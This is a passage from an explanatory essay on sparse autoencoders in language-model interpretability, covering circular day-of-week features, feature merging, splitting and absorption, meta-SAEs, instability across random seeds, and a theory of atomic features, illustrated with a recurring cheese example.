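They searched for such features with SAEs. An SAE has a reason to cover a circle with many latents in slightly different directions, since with only two it would have to activate both for most points. So the researchers grouped latents with similar directions and looked at the shape that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B they found days and months. The positions are roughly

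$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

for day $k$, counting from Monday as 0. Monday is at (1, 0), and two days later is a turn of 103 degrees, to (−0.22, 0.97).

To see whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly for days and 125 of 144 for months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10, about what it would get by guessing, so it seems unable to use them for this task.

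In Mistral and Llama, the researchers then moved the representation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation vector with its average over all the problems. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole vector did. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answer depended largely on the angle. The circle can also represent times between days, with "very late on Monday" lying towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" towards Sunday.

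An arrangement like this could come from word statistics. Nava and Wyart cite earlier work that derives circles for the months from how often words occur together. But the interventions show that the model uses the circle, whatever its origin. There is no comparable evidence for the token vectors of animals.

The days of the week are a real counterpart of Bushnaq's hypothetical animals, with seven directions in two dimensions instead of 1,000 in 50. The Monday direction has a dot product of 1 with Monday and 0.62 with Sunday and Tuesday, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. In that sense, each day has its own direction, but Monday has no component outside the plane it shares with the other days, at least for these problems. The plane's two coordinates are not attributes of the days either, because rotating the axes would give different numbers that describe the days just as well.

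It is unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and they don't know whether few exist or their method misses them. Kinds of cheese might lie on a curve from fresh to aged, for example, but nobody seems to have looked. An SAE can also make the days of the week look like separate dedicated representations, with latents labelled "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, even when the model is using positions on a single circle.

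## What finding a feature for a concept does and does not show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce a latent labelled "cheese", like the one Neuronpedia lists for Llama 3.1 8B, even if the model represents cheese only as a bundle of attributes. SAE training favors having few active latents, and a single "cheese" latent can replace separate ones for "dairy", "solid", "salty" and "aged".

### Nine latents instead of six

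Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the problem with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose each of the six properties has its own direction, all six directions are at right angles, and a blue square has blue and square at strength 1 each. An SAE can then rebuild every coloured shape perfectly in two ways:

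| | One latent per colour and per shape | One latent per coloured shape |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Active for a blue square | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
| Sum of latent values | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The "blue square" latent has a value of √2 because the vector for a blue square has that length and the latent points along it. If the SAE's loss penalises the sum of the values, using the nine latents reduces that penalty by about 30%. If the SAE instead keeps a fixed number of latents active, each coloured shape uses one of them rather than two, which leaves one for something else in the text. So a large SAE will tend to find nine features for coloured shapes in a model that has none. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier forum post from the same project, mentions that wide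 enough SAEs do learn "red triangle" in toy models.

If the four attributes of cheese are at right angles and equally strong, the penalty is 4 when each has its own feature and √4 = 2 when one feature combines them. The reduction grows with the number of attributes, as in Bushnaq's example of an elephant with 50 attributes.

Merging is less likely when the dictionary is small. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents but 100 merged ones, so an SAE with 50 latents would do better with the separate ones. A small SAE can therefore learn separate latents where a large one learns merged latents from the same model. Merging is also less likely when attributes vary in strength. If blue has strength 2 and square has strength 1, the closest a "blue square" latent can get is 1.5 of each, which leaves an error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Such variation probably does little to prevent merging for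 cheese, whose attributes tend to come in similar proportions.

### Splitting and absorption

Merging is the reverse of what Bricken and colleagues called *feature splitting*, in which several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent. In their one-layer model, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, even though the model may use the general category.

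A large SAE might have latents for cheese in recipes, cheese on a board and the photographer's "say cheese", but none for cheese in general. That would be weak evidence that the model lacks a single variable for cheese, though Peng and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that split features should return in even larger SAEs.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice, because the broad latent is still there but fails to activate on some examples of the concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies latents for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is easy to check. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" is active instead.

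The direction of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe finds for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But the "short" latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it weakened the model's preference for the right letter far more than ablating any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the S direction from the latent, ablating it had little effect. The activation vector therefore contained the information that "short" starts with S, but in a latent whose label would not mention it.

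The sparsity penalty is again the cause. Suppose dairy and cheese each have their own direction, at right angles, and cheese is never active without dairy. On a text about cheese, separate latents at strength 1 add up to a penalty of 2. If the cheese latent points halfway between the two directions, the dairy latent can stay at zero and the penalty falls to 1.41. Texts about milk still activate only the dairy latent, so their reconstruction and penalty don't change. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, its latent absorbed the other's direction, even though the SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features.

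In this example, the SAE's cheese latent mixes an identity component with dairy, and the separate dairy latent is inactive on "cheese". This pattern doesn't show that the model treats cheese as a unit. Even if the model had no identity component, a latent that merged dairy with solid could have the same label and leave the dairy latent inactive.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that about half of the tokens that activate an absorbing latent do not start with the absorbed letter, so the two concepts merely overlap. This contradicts the usual description of absorption, in which a specific concept absorbs a more general one that contains it. A latent can also miss a token without absorption.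 Among Indonesian verbs with the prefix "ber-", a probe correctly classified the first letter of 84 that the main latent had missed, but another latent had absorbed the letter in only one of them. The paper attributes the other misses to the model representing the first letter of these verbs only weakly. If a dairy latent does not activate on "paneer", a cheese latent may have absorbed dairy, or the model may barely represent paneer as dairy.

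### SAEs that keep their general latents

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced both problems by changing what the SAE has to do. A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, rebuilds each activation vector several times from larger and larger parts of its dictionary. The main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

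where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes in $M$ were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose the dairy latent is among the first 2,048 and the cheese latent is not. The dairy latent now has to be active on "cheese", because otherwise the smallest reconstruction would lack the dairy part.

With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate in the first-letter test was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a comparable standard SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, while the standard SAE needed three. But the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

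A cheese latent that appears late in a Matryoshka dictionary should be somewhat better evidence of a single cheese representation than one in a standard SAE. If the model represented cheese only as a bundle of attributes, and the early latents covered all of them, those latents would reconstruct the vector and leave nothing for a cheese latent to add. But the early latents might not include one for "curdled", and the apparent cheese latent could then represent only that attribute. Researchers also choose the nested dictionary sizes in $M$, which presumably affects how general the early latents are.

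### Moving latents between SAEs

Because dictionary size affects the answer so much, we need to ask whether any size is the right one. Leask and colleagues tested whether any SAE finds *canonical* units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling the number of latents each time, from 768 to 98,304.

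Leask and colleagues compare SAEs of two sizes by *SAE stitching*. They add the contribution of one latent from the larger SAE to the output of the smaller one and check whether the reconstruction improves. If it does, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a *novel* latent. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and adding the latent counts it twice, like the sum over elephant, size and greyness in Bushnaq's example. Such a latent does help if it replaces the ones it duplicates, so they call it a *reconstruction* latent.

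Testing every combination would take far too long, so they compared the direction of each latent in the larger SAE with every direction in the smaller one, and classed the latent as novel if its highest cosine similarity was below 0.7. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the closest direction in the SAE with 768 latents has a similarity of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error is 0.77 higher than the larger one's when this latent is active, and 0.48 higher when it is inactive.

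The larger of these two SAEs has 657 novel latents. Adding all of them to the smaller one reduced its error by almost 10%. Leask and colleagues then swapped groups of reconstruction latents for their counterparts, which on average reduced both the error and the number of active latents. They repeated the two steps to move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288.

Novel latents show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. The reconstruction latents are more relevant to the cheese example. Some were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE, as feature splitting would predict, but others closely matched several of its latents at once. The larger SAE had apparently merged those latents, as in the example of the coloured shapes.

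The 0.7 threshold can miss this kind of merging. If a cheese latent is an equal mixture of four attributes at right angles, its cosine similarity with each of them is only 0.5. The threshold would class it as novel even if the smaller SAE had a perfect latent for every attribute. Leask and colleagues found that latents below the threshold tend to improve the reconstruction when added, so most of them probably carry new information, but any particular one may not.

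### Taking latents apart

The directions of merged latents still reflect the concepts that were merged. In the coloured-shapes example, before the directions are scaled to length one, "blue square" minus "blue circle" is the same vector as "red square" minus "red circle". An SAE trained on the nine directions could therefore rebuild them from colours and shapes. Leask and colleagues call this kind of SAE a *meta-SAE* and its entries *meta-latents*. It is trained only on the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE, not on text or model activations.

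They trained a meta-SAE on the 49,152 directions of their second-largest SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction, and explained 55.47% of the variance. This is far more than one would expect from unrelated directions, so the latents of a large SAE clearly share parts. By a rough calculation, the four best matches among 2,304 random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would explain only about 5% of another random direction, though a trained dictionary would do somewhat better.

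The best-known example is a latent for Albert Einstein. In the version described by Bart and colleagues, six meta-latents are active for it, with these values:

| Meta-latent | Value |
|---|---|
| science and scientists | 0.31 |
| prominent figures | 0.30 |
| cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| words that start with a capital E | 0.19 |

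The list of meta-latents for the Einstein direction looks very much like a bundle of attributes, but it describes Einstein rather loosely. It includes nothing about relativity and would fit Johann Encke, a German astronomer, nearly as well. If the meta-latents had length one and were at right angles to each other, they would account for about 37% of the Einstein direction, which is the sum of the squared values. Meta-latents for science and astronomy probably overlap, which would raise the figure.

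The example also shows a problem with stitching's 0.7 threshold. The latents in the 3,072-latent SAE that best match the Einstein latent are for similar things, such as scientists, prominent figures and Germany, but the highest cosine similarity is only 0.39. Because this is below 0.7, stitching would class the Einstein latent as novel relative to that SAE. The meta-SAE instead breaks it down into familiar parts, and both descriptions may be partly right.

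To check the decompositions more widely, Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe the latents and meta-latents. For each of 1,000 random latents, they gave it the descriptions of the active meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents. "Science, famous people, German" is enough to pick out Einstein from a list with rugby and the Android operating system, but it might not be enough if the list included Max Planck. The result is therefore good evidence that the meta-latents are about the right topics, but weaker evidence that they capture the whole of each latent.

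Bart and colleagues also used meta-latents to edit what GPT-2 small predicts about cities. Replacing the Tokyo latent with the Paris latent changed the predicted country, continent, language and currency together. By editing the meta-latents within those latents instead, they could make the model predict French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency while keeping the city in Japan. The meta-latents can therefore affect the output separately, at least to some extent. This was an informal test on three cities, and it doesn't show that the model's representation of Tokyo consists only of these meta-latents.

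### The unexplained 45%

The meta-SAE leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained. If large SAE latents were only combinations of the meta-latents, there would be no remainder. The remainder could be the identity components of Einstein, rugby and the rest, but there are also less interesting explanations.

One possible explanation for the result is the limit of about four active meta-latents. If a latent is a bundle of $n$ equally strong attributes at right angles, the best four explain $4/n$ of its squared length. With seven attributes, that is 57%, very close to the actual result, without any identity component. But a latent with four attributes and an identity component that makes up 45% of its squared length would give 55%, so the result is consistent with both.

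The remainder may also contain attributes that the small dictionary lacks, such as relativity, which is very important for the Einstein latent but for few others. Some of the remainder may come from imprecise SAE training rather than from the model. Researchers commonly treat two latents from different SAEs as the same feature if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, but at that value each latent's direction accounts for only about half of the other's squared length (0.7² = 0.49).

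A more basic problem is that the meta-SAE was unlikely to find an identity component even if one existed. With 49,152 latents and about four active meta-latents for each, the average meta-latent is active for about 85 latents. A component specific to Einstein would take up a whole meta-latent but improve the reconstruction of only one direction. Training therefore pushes anything specific to one latent into the remainder. A method that can only find shared parts will split a concept into shared parts and an unexplained remainder, whether the model has one representation of the concept or only features that fire together. Learning more would require testing what the model does when given the remainder without the attributes, which Leask and colleagues did not do.

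It is also unclear whether the meta-latents are more basic than the latents. Many of them closely resemble latents from an ordinary SAE of similar size, and Bart and colleagues say they would not be surprised if the two were equally easy to break down. They add that Einstein may sometimes be the more useful level of description, much as biologists study both cells and organisms.

How easily latents can be broken into simpler ones also depends on how researchers train the SAE. Bussmann and colleagues trained meta-SAEs on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the latent directions of a standard SAE, and 42% for a Matryoshka SAE of the same size. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and its meta-SAE together, with a penalty on every latent that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. In GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between latents by 7.5%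 and split a latent for the word "too" into one for "excessively" and one for "also". With a much stronger penalty, the SAE's reconstruction became clearly worse and the correlation rose, perhaps because the SAE then had to separate directions that belong together. Levinson grants that Einstein may still merit its own latent.

### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Canonical units would also have to be unique, so two SAEs trained in the same way should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia 160M. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximize the total similarity of the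 pairs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the latents were shared between the two SAEs. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. So one SAE may have a clean latent for cheese while another SAE trained on the same model has none. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations,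 not a list of the features the model actually uses.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that two SAEs learn the same latents either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. For one common design on Gemma 2 2B, SAEs trained on 50 million reconstructed activations almost as well as those trained on the full 500 million, but only 29% of the latents matched by the same strict standard. With 5 million, only 2% matched. They also proved that two SAEs converge on the same latents as the data grows if, among other conditions, there is a single best dictionary, ignoring the order of its entries. When two quite different dictionaries do almost equally well, small accidents of training can determine which one an SAE learns.

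How well SAEs agree depends heavily on their design. Leask and colleagues used a looser standard, comparing only decoder directions, and found that 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size. Their SAEs penalise the sum of latent values, while most of those in Paulo and Belrose's study keep a fixed number of latents active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the difference on GPT-2. In 96 SAEs of the fixed-number kind, 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. With a penalty on the sum and about as many active latents, these figures were 81% and 0.3%, but reconstruction was worse. Training the fixed-number SAEs for longer reduced the share of unstable latents only to about 8%.

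The unstable latents matter less than one would expect from their number. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents were also more likely to respond to capital letters, punctuation or fragments of words, so a latent for cheese would probably be stable.

Individual unstable latents rarely recur from one training run to another, but together they occupy much the same part of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features shared a two-dimensional plane and 80 others did not. Different SAEs found the same 80 directions but divided up the plane differently. Bushnaq's 1,000 animals in 50 dimensions are similarly crowded, though much less severely. So an unstable latent for a concept might be a sign that the concept has no direction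 outside a space it shares with many other concepts.

Checking whether a latent recurs across seeds helps separate features of the model from artefacts of the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Many latents still received labels that predicted their activity well, but hardly any recurred across seeds. So a convincing "cheese" label does not by itself show that a latent reflects something the model has learned.

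But a latent that recurs in every run may still be a merged one, because training favours merging in every run. All 96 SAEs could have a "blue square" latent even if the model stores only colours and shapes. Leask and colleagues' SAEs showed both recurrence and merging. The SAEs had 94% of their latents in common, and a meta-SAE trained on the latent directions of one of them broke Einstein down into science, fame and Germany.

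## The theory that atomic features exist and its tests

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case so far that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of units, which they call atomic features. One reason to doubt this is that two SAEs can divide up the same activations differently, and a larger SAE can split or merge the latents of a smaller one, which might suggest that the activations have no definite parts. Peng and colleagues turn the linear representation hypothesis into an exact postulate, prove what follows from it (with proofs checked in the proof assistant Lean), and test the consequences on SAEs of many sizes.

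### The postulate

The postulate puts exact conditions on the formula for linear representation:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

- $x$ is a text and $f(x)$ is the model's vector for it, a list of $d$ numbers.
- $A$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $M$ columns. Each column has length one and is the direction of one atomic feature. $M$ is much larger than $d$.
- $z(x)$ lists the strengths of all $M$ features in the text. No strength is negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero.

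Peng and colleagues call $M$ the dictionary size and $K$ the description length, by analogy with a vocabulary of $M$ words in which $K$ words are enough to describe any situation.

The directions also have to be different enough from each other. For some fixed number $\gamma$ above zero, and for every list $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma\,\|v\|$$

If two texts have different features, the difference between their lists has at most $2K$ nonzero entries, so $A$ cannot turn both lists into the same vector. Therefore $f(x)$ determines $z(x)$, though working it out may take a nonlinear calculation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, separates the claim that features are written linearly from the claim that they can be read linearly. The postulate includes only the first claim, so a dot product may not be enough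 to read an atomic feature.

### Why only one dictionary is efficient

Someone who sees a tree next to a sidewalk from their window every day might invent the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word in their dictionary and in each description. But to describe a tree by itself, they would have to add a word such as "nosidewalk" and say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Their dictionary would then have as many words as if they had chosen "tree" and "sidewalk", and they would need two words instead of one to describe a lone tree.

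Theorem 1 is a general version of this. Suppose the postulate holds and the texts are *rich*, meaning that every set of $K$ features occurs together somewhere, in freely varying proportions. Then, for any other dictionary that meets the same conditions and rebuilds every vector exactly:

- its description length cannot be less than $K$;
- if its size is $M$ and its description length is $K$, it is the atomic dictionary with the entries in a different order;
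- if its size is less than $M$, it needs at least $2K$ entries for some texts.

To prove the last part, Peng and colleagues link each atomic direction to the entries that the rival dictionary uses to rebuild it. They show that if the rival always uses fewer than $2K$ entries at once, each atomic direction can be matched with a different linked entry, so the rival must have at least $M$ entries.

The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes from the previous section because that example isn't rich. No object is both red and blue, and an object's colour and shape always have the same strength. Nine merged latents such as "blue square" can therefore rebuild every vector exactly with a description length of 1, while separate latents for the three colours and three shapes have a description length of 2. If blue could have strength 2 while square had strength 1, the "blue square" latent would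 no longer give an exact copy. So whether there is only one efficient dictionary depends on how freely the features vary in the texts.

### What SAEs should recover

Theorem 1 concerns exact descriptions, but a real SAE gives an approximate one, usually has fewer latents than there are features, and learns from a particular set of texts. Theorem 2, the *recovery principle*, covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the total of these shares for all features except the $m$ most common. A sufficiently good dictionary with $m$ entries and the right description length recovers every feature for which

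$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where the constant $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer features pass the test. Small SAEs should therefore find the most common features, and larger ones should find the same features plus some rarer ones.

The guarantee is fairly weak. If the shares fall off as $1/i^2$, then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$. Even with $C = 1$, the theorem would guarantee only about $\sqrt{131{,}072} \approx 362$ features for an SAE with 131,072 latents. Peng and colleagues' simulated SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. It is also uncertain how closely real SAEs match the theorem's near-optimal dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the simple encoder in most SAEs is probably not expressive enough to find the usual solutions to this kind of problem.

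Theorem 2 requires that any feature sometimes occurs without any given other feature. Hierarchies break this rule, because a text about cheddar is always about cheese. Theorem 3 deals with families in which a child feature is never active without its parent. It guarantees that a large enough SAE has one latent that is active on nearly the same texts as the parent and one for each child, but it does not guarantee their directions. Suppose dairy lies along (1, 0), cheese adds (0, 1), and a text has both at strength 1. The same vector can come from a different cheese direction:

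$$1 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0, 1) = 1.5 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (-0.5,\ 1) = (1, 1)$$

Both versions have a dairy latent and a cheese latent that are active on the right texts. But they divide the vector differently between cheese and dairy, and isolating an identity component would require knowing how much belongs to each.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Both are embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector that can be compared with others, for example in a search system. They computed vectors for about 90 million texts and trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, doubling the size each time. They allowed 32 active latents in the smaller SAEs and up to 128 in the largest.

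#### Latents that persist

If the recovery principle is right, many latents in a small SAE should have a counterpart in every larger one. The researchers counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and they matched each latent to at most one other. They also trained some of the Gemini SAEs again with a different random seed:

| SAE size | Gemini latents found in every larger SAE | Nemotron latents found in every larger SAE | Gemini latents found in an SAE of the same size with another seed |
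|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The figure of about 70% for SAEs with 4,096 latents is the most favourable of the three. The lower figure at 32,768 is less of a problem for the theory than it looks, because only 54.5% of the Gemini latents at that size reappear even in a second SAE of the same size, so many more than that are unlikely to persist in larger ones. As the theory predicts, latents that persist also tend to be active on more texts. This is weaker evidence, since an SAE would probably learn common features more reliably whether or not they were atomic.

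Persistence also depends on the number of active latents. When the researchers allowed the SAEs with 4,096 latents 128 active latents, as many as the largest, persistence fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron.

To roughly estimate how well a representation that satisfied the postulate would do, the researchers generated vectors from 4,096 known features, eight at a time, and matched latents by when they were active instead of by direction. In one typical setting, 94–96% of latents persisted at a threshold of 0.8. With real embeddings and a looser threshold of 0.7, 60% persisted for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron at size 4,096. The simulation was easier in some ways, because its largest SAE had exactly as many latents as there were features, but the real embeddings still fit the theory only partly.

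#### Latents shared across training data and models

SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five selections of the data, including one with Wikipedia-based datasets and one without. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one SAE had a match in another. At most 15% of principal components, the perpendicular axes along which a set of vectors varies most, had a match, and typically only about 1% did. Chance can't explain the matches between SAEs, because two random directions in Gemini's 3,072 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.02. However, principal components are a fairly weak comparison, since each one usually blends many features in a way that depends on the whole dataset.

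*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, an earlier version of the paper, also predicted that SAEs for different embedding models would share features. Between the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, about 11,000 pairs of latents (8% of each dictionary) have activity with a correlation of at least 0.7. One pair, with a correlation of 0.79, responds to butter. Both latents also respond to butterfish and West Buttercreek Airport, so they seem to track the word as well as the food.

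#### Parents and children

The researchers tested the prediction about hierarchies on the first letters of words, cities with their countries and continents, and the classification of living things from kingdom to genus. For each category, they chose the single latent that best predicted it on half the examples, then scored that latent on the other half. Average scores at every level were highest in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, so the larger SAEs did not lose broad categories as they gained narrow ones.

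Some broad latents disappeared at middle sizes and later returned. This table gives the share of words with four different beginnings that activate the best Gemini latent for "starts with a":

| SAE size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The researchers also looked for hierarchies without choosing categories in advance. They linked two latents in the largest Gemini SAE if the broader one was active on most of the texts that activated the narrower one, but not the other way round. The 114,762 links include a chain from food to cheese to cheddar. The cheese latent is also linked to narrower latents for mozzarella, blue cheeses, Gruyère and Emmental, and Brie and Camembert. It responds to the French and Japanese words for cheese, and to an album called *Cheese*.

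So even a very large SAE has a latent for cheese in general alongside latents for particular cheeses. This is evidence against the idea that "cheese" is only a coarse label that splits into varieties in a large enough dictionary. It is much weaker evidence on whether the concept is made of attributes such as dairy and salty, because a latent that merges those attributes could have the same child latents.

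### Molecules

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with what they call *molecules*, latents whose directions combine several atomic directions. In their example, "pet", "cat" and "dog" are atomic features. A text about a cat has pet and cat at strength 1, and a text about a dog has pet and dog at strength 1. If the three directions are at right angles, the result depends on how many latents the SAE can spend on this family:

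| Latents | Directions | Active for a cat | Squared error for a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mostly pet, with some cat and dog | the only latent | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | pet + cat | 0 |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | pet, cat | 0 |

An SAE with one latent or three has a latent that is active on every text about pets. An SAE with two latents has no such latent, although both of its latents' directions contain "pet". The same pattern appears for words that start with "a", where the middle-sized SAE has latents that combine "a" with "ab", "ap" or "as".

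In this small example, however, the third latent doesn't reduce the error, and it doubles the number of active latents. It helps an SAE only if the strengths vary, for example in a text that is largely about pets and only slightly about cats, or if some texts are about pets in general. Theorem 3 assumes that the strengths vary in this way.

The number of active latents may matter more than the size of the dictionary. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents at every dictionary size, the "starts with a" latent no longer disappeared at middle sizes. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, the latent's disappearance and return are not good evidence for the effect of dictionary size alone.

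Molecules could also explain latents that mix several meanings. One latent in the Gemini SAE with 4,096 entries responds to the word "transform", to electrical transformers and to the Transformers toys and films. The researchers rebuilt its direction from the latents of the largest SAE, which has separate latents for each meaning. They treat the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms, but those latents might also be molecules that a still larger SAE would break up.

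In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, its latents mix the correlated features. They consider both conditions almost certain to hold for SAEs trained on language models. The finding fits the view that latents in small SAEs are molecular, meaning that they combine several atomic features. But it also means that a latent that persists across SAEs of many sizes may be a mixture in all of them.

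Splitting also has a rival explanation. Dalili and Mahdavi argue in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that some features have several dimensions, and that an SAE needs many latents to cover such a feature because each latent has only one direction. The circle for the days of the week is one such feature. Peng and colleagues reply that features with one direction each can also produce such shapes. They recovered a geometric arrangement of all 366 dates of the year from only twelve month-related latents in the largest Gemini SAE. Both views are therefore compatible with the same arrangement, and the result doesn't show which description the model uses.

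### Features that always occur together

Theorem 2 does not apply to two features that are active on exactly the same texts, and no amount of data would help. Suppose a model has an identity component for cheese with direction $a_c$ and a feature for rennet, the enzyme that curdles milk, with direction $a_r$. If both are active only on texts about cheese, and rennet is always half as strong, then

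$$s\,a_c + 0.5s\,a_r = s\,(a_c + 0.5\,a_r)$$

for cheese at strength $s$. The vectors vary along a single direction, exactly as they would if the model had only one feature. If the two strengths varied separately, the vectors would spread out over part of a plane. An SAE could then find the plane, but many different pairs of directions would describe it equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about any method that learns only by reconstructing activations: it needs further assumptions to separate features that always occur together.

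Other foods separate the properties dairy, solid, salty and aged. Milk, for example, is dairy but not solid, and ham is salty but not dairy. But if the vectors for cheese have a part that no other food shares, an SAE may find that part but wouldn't show whether it means cheese or a property that only cheese has. Texts that break the usual pattern, such as ones about cheese made without rennet, would help if the model represents the difference.

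The condition on $A$ can also prevent the theory from counting both a concept and its attributes as atomic features. Suppose the four attributes have directions at right angles, and cheese has its own direction equal to half their sum. Subtracting the four attributes at strength 0.5 from cheese at strength 1 gives zero. That combination uses five entries, so the condition fails whenever $K$ is 3 or more. The theory then cannot count both cheese and its four attributes as atomic features, even if different parts of the model read all five directions.

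The theorems show what follows if the postulate is true. The tests support the postulate only to the extent that other theories would predict different results. For example, a latent that merges a very common combination of features might also persist across SAE sizes and training sets. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies what the best dictionaries look like without assuming that sparse features generated the data.

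### Applying the theorem to animals and attributes

Bushnaq's hypothetical model, in which 1,000 animals and 50 attributes span the same 50-dimensional space, shows what Theorem 1 can and cannot settle. Suppose each text involves at most three animals, in any combination and with freely varying strengths. The two dictionaries then compare as follows:

| | Animals | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size | 1,000 | 50 |
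| Description length | 3 | 50 |

If the animal directions are different enough to satisfy the condition on $A$, the animals are the atomic features. The attribute dictionary is smaller, but it needs 50 entries per text, far more than $2K = 6$ for three animals per text. Allowing more animals per text would not change the result. The condition on $A$ requires any $2K$ animal directions to be independent, and a 50-dimensional space has at most 50 independent directions, so $2K$ cannot exceed the 50 entries that the attribute dictionary needs.

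The attributes could not replace the atomic dictionary either, because they are not rich. There are only 1,000 animals and each text has three, so the attributes' values never vary freely and always fall in one of a limited number of three-dimensional slices of the space.

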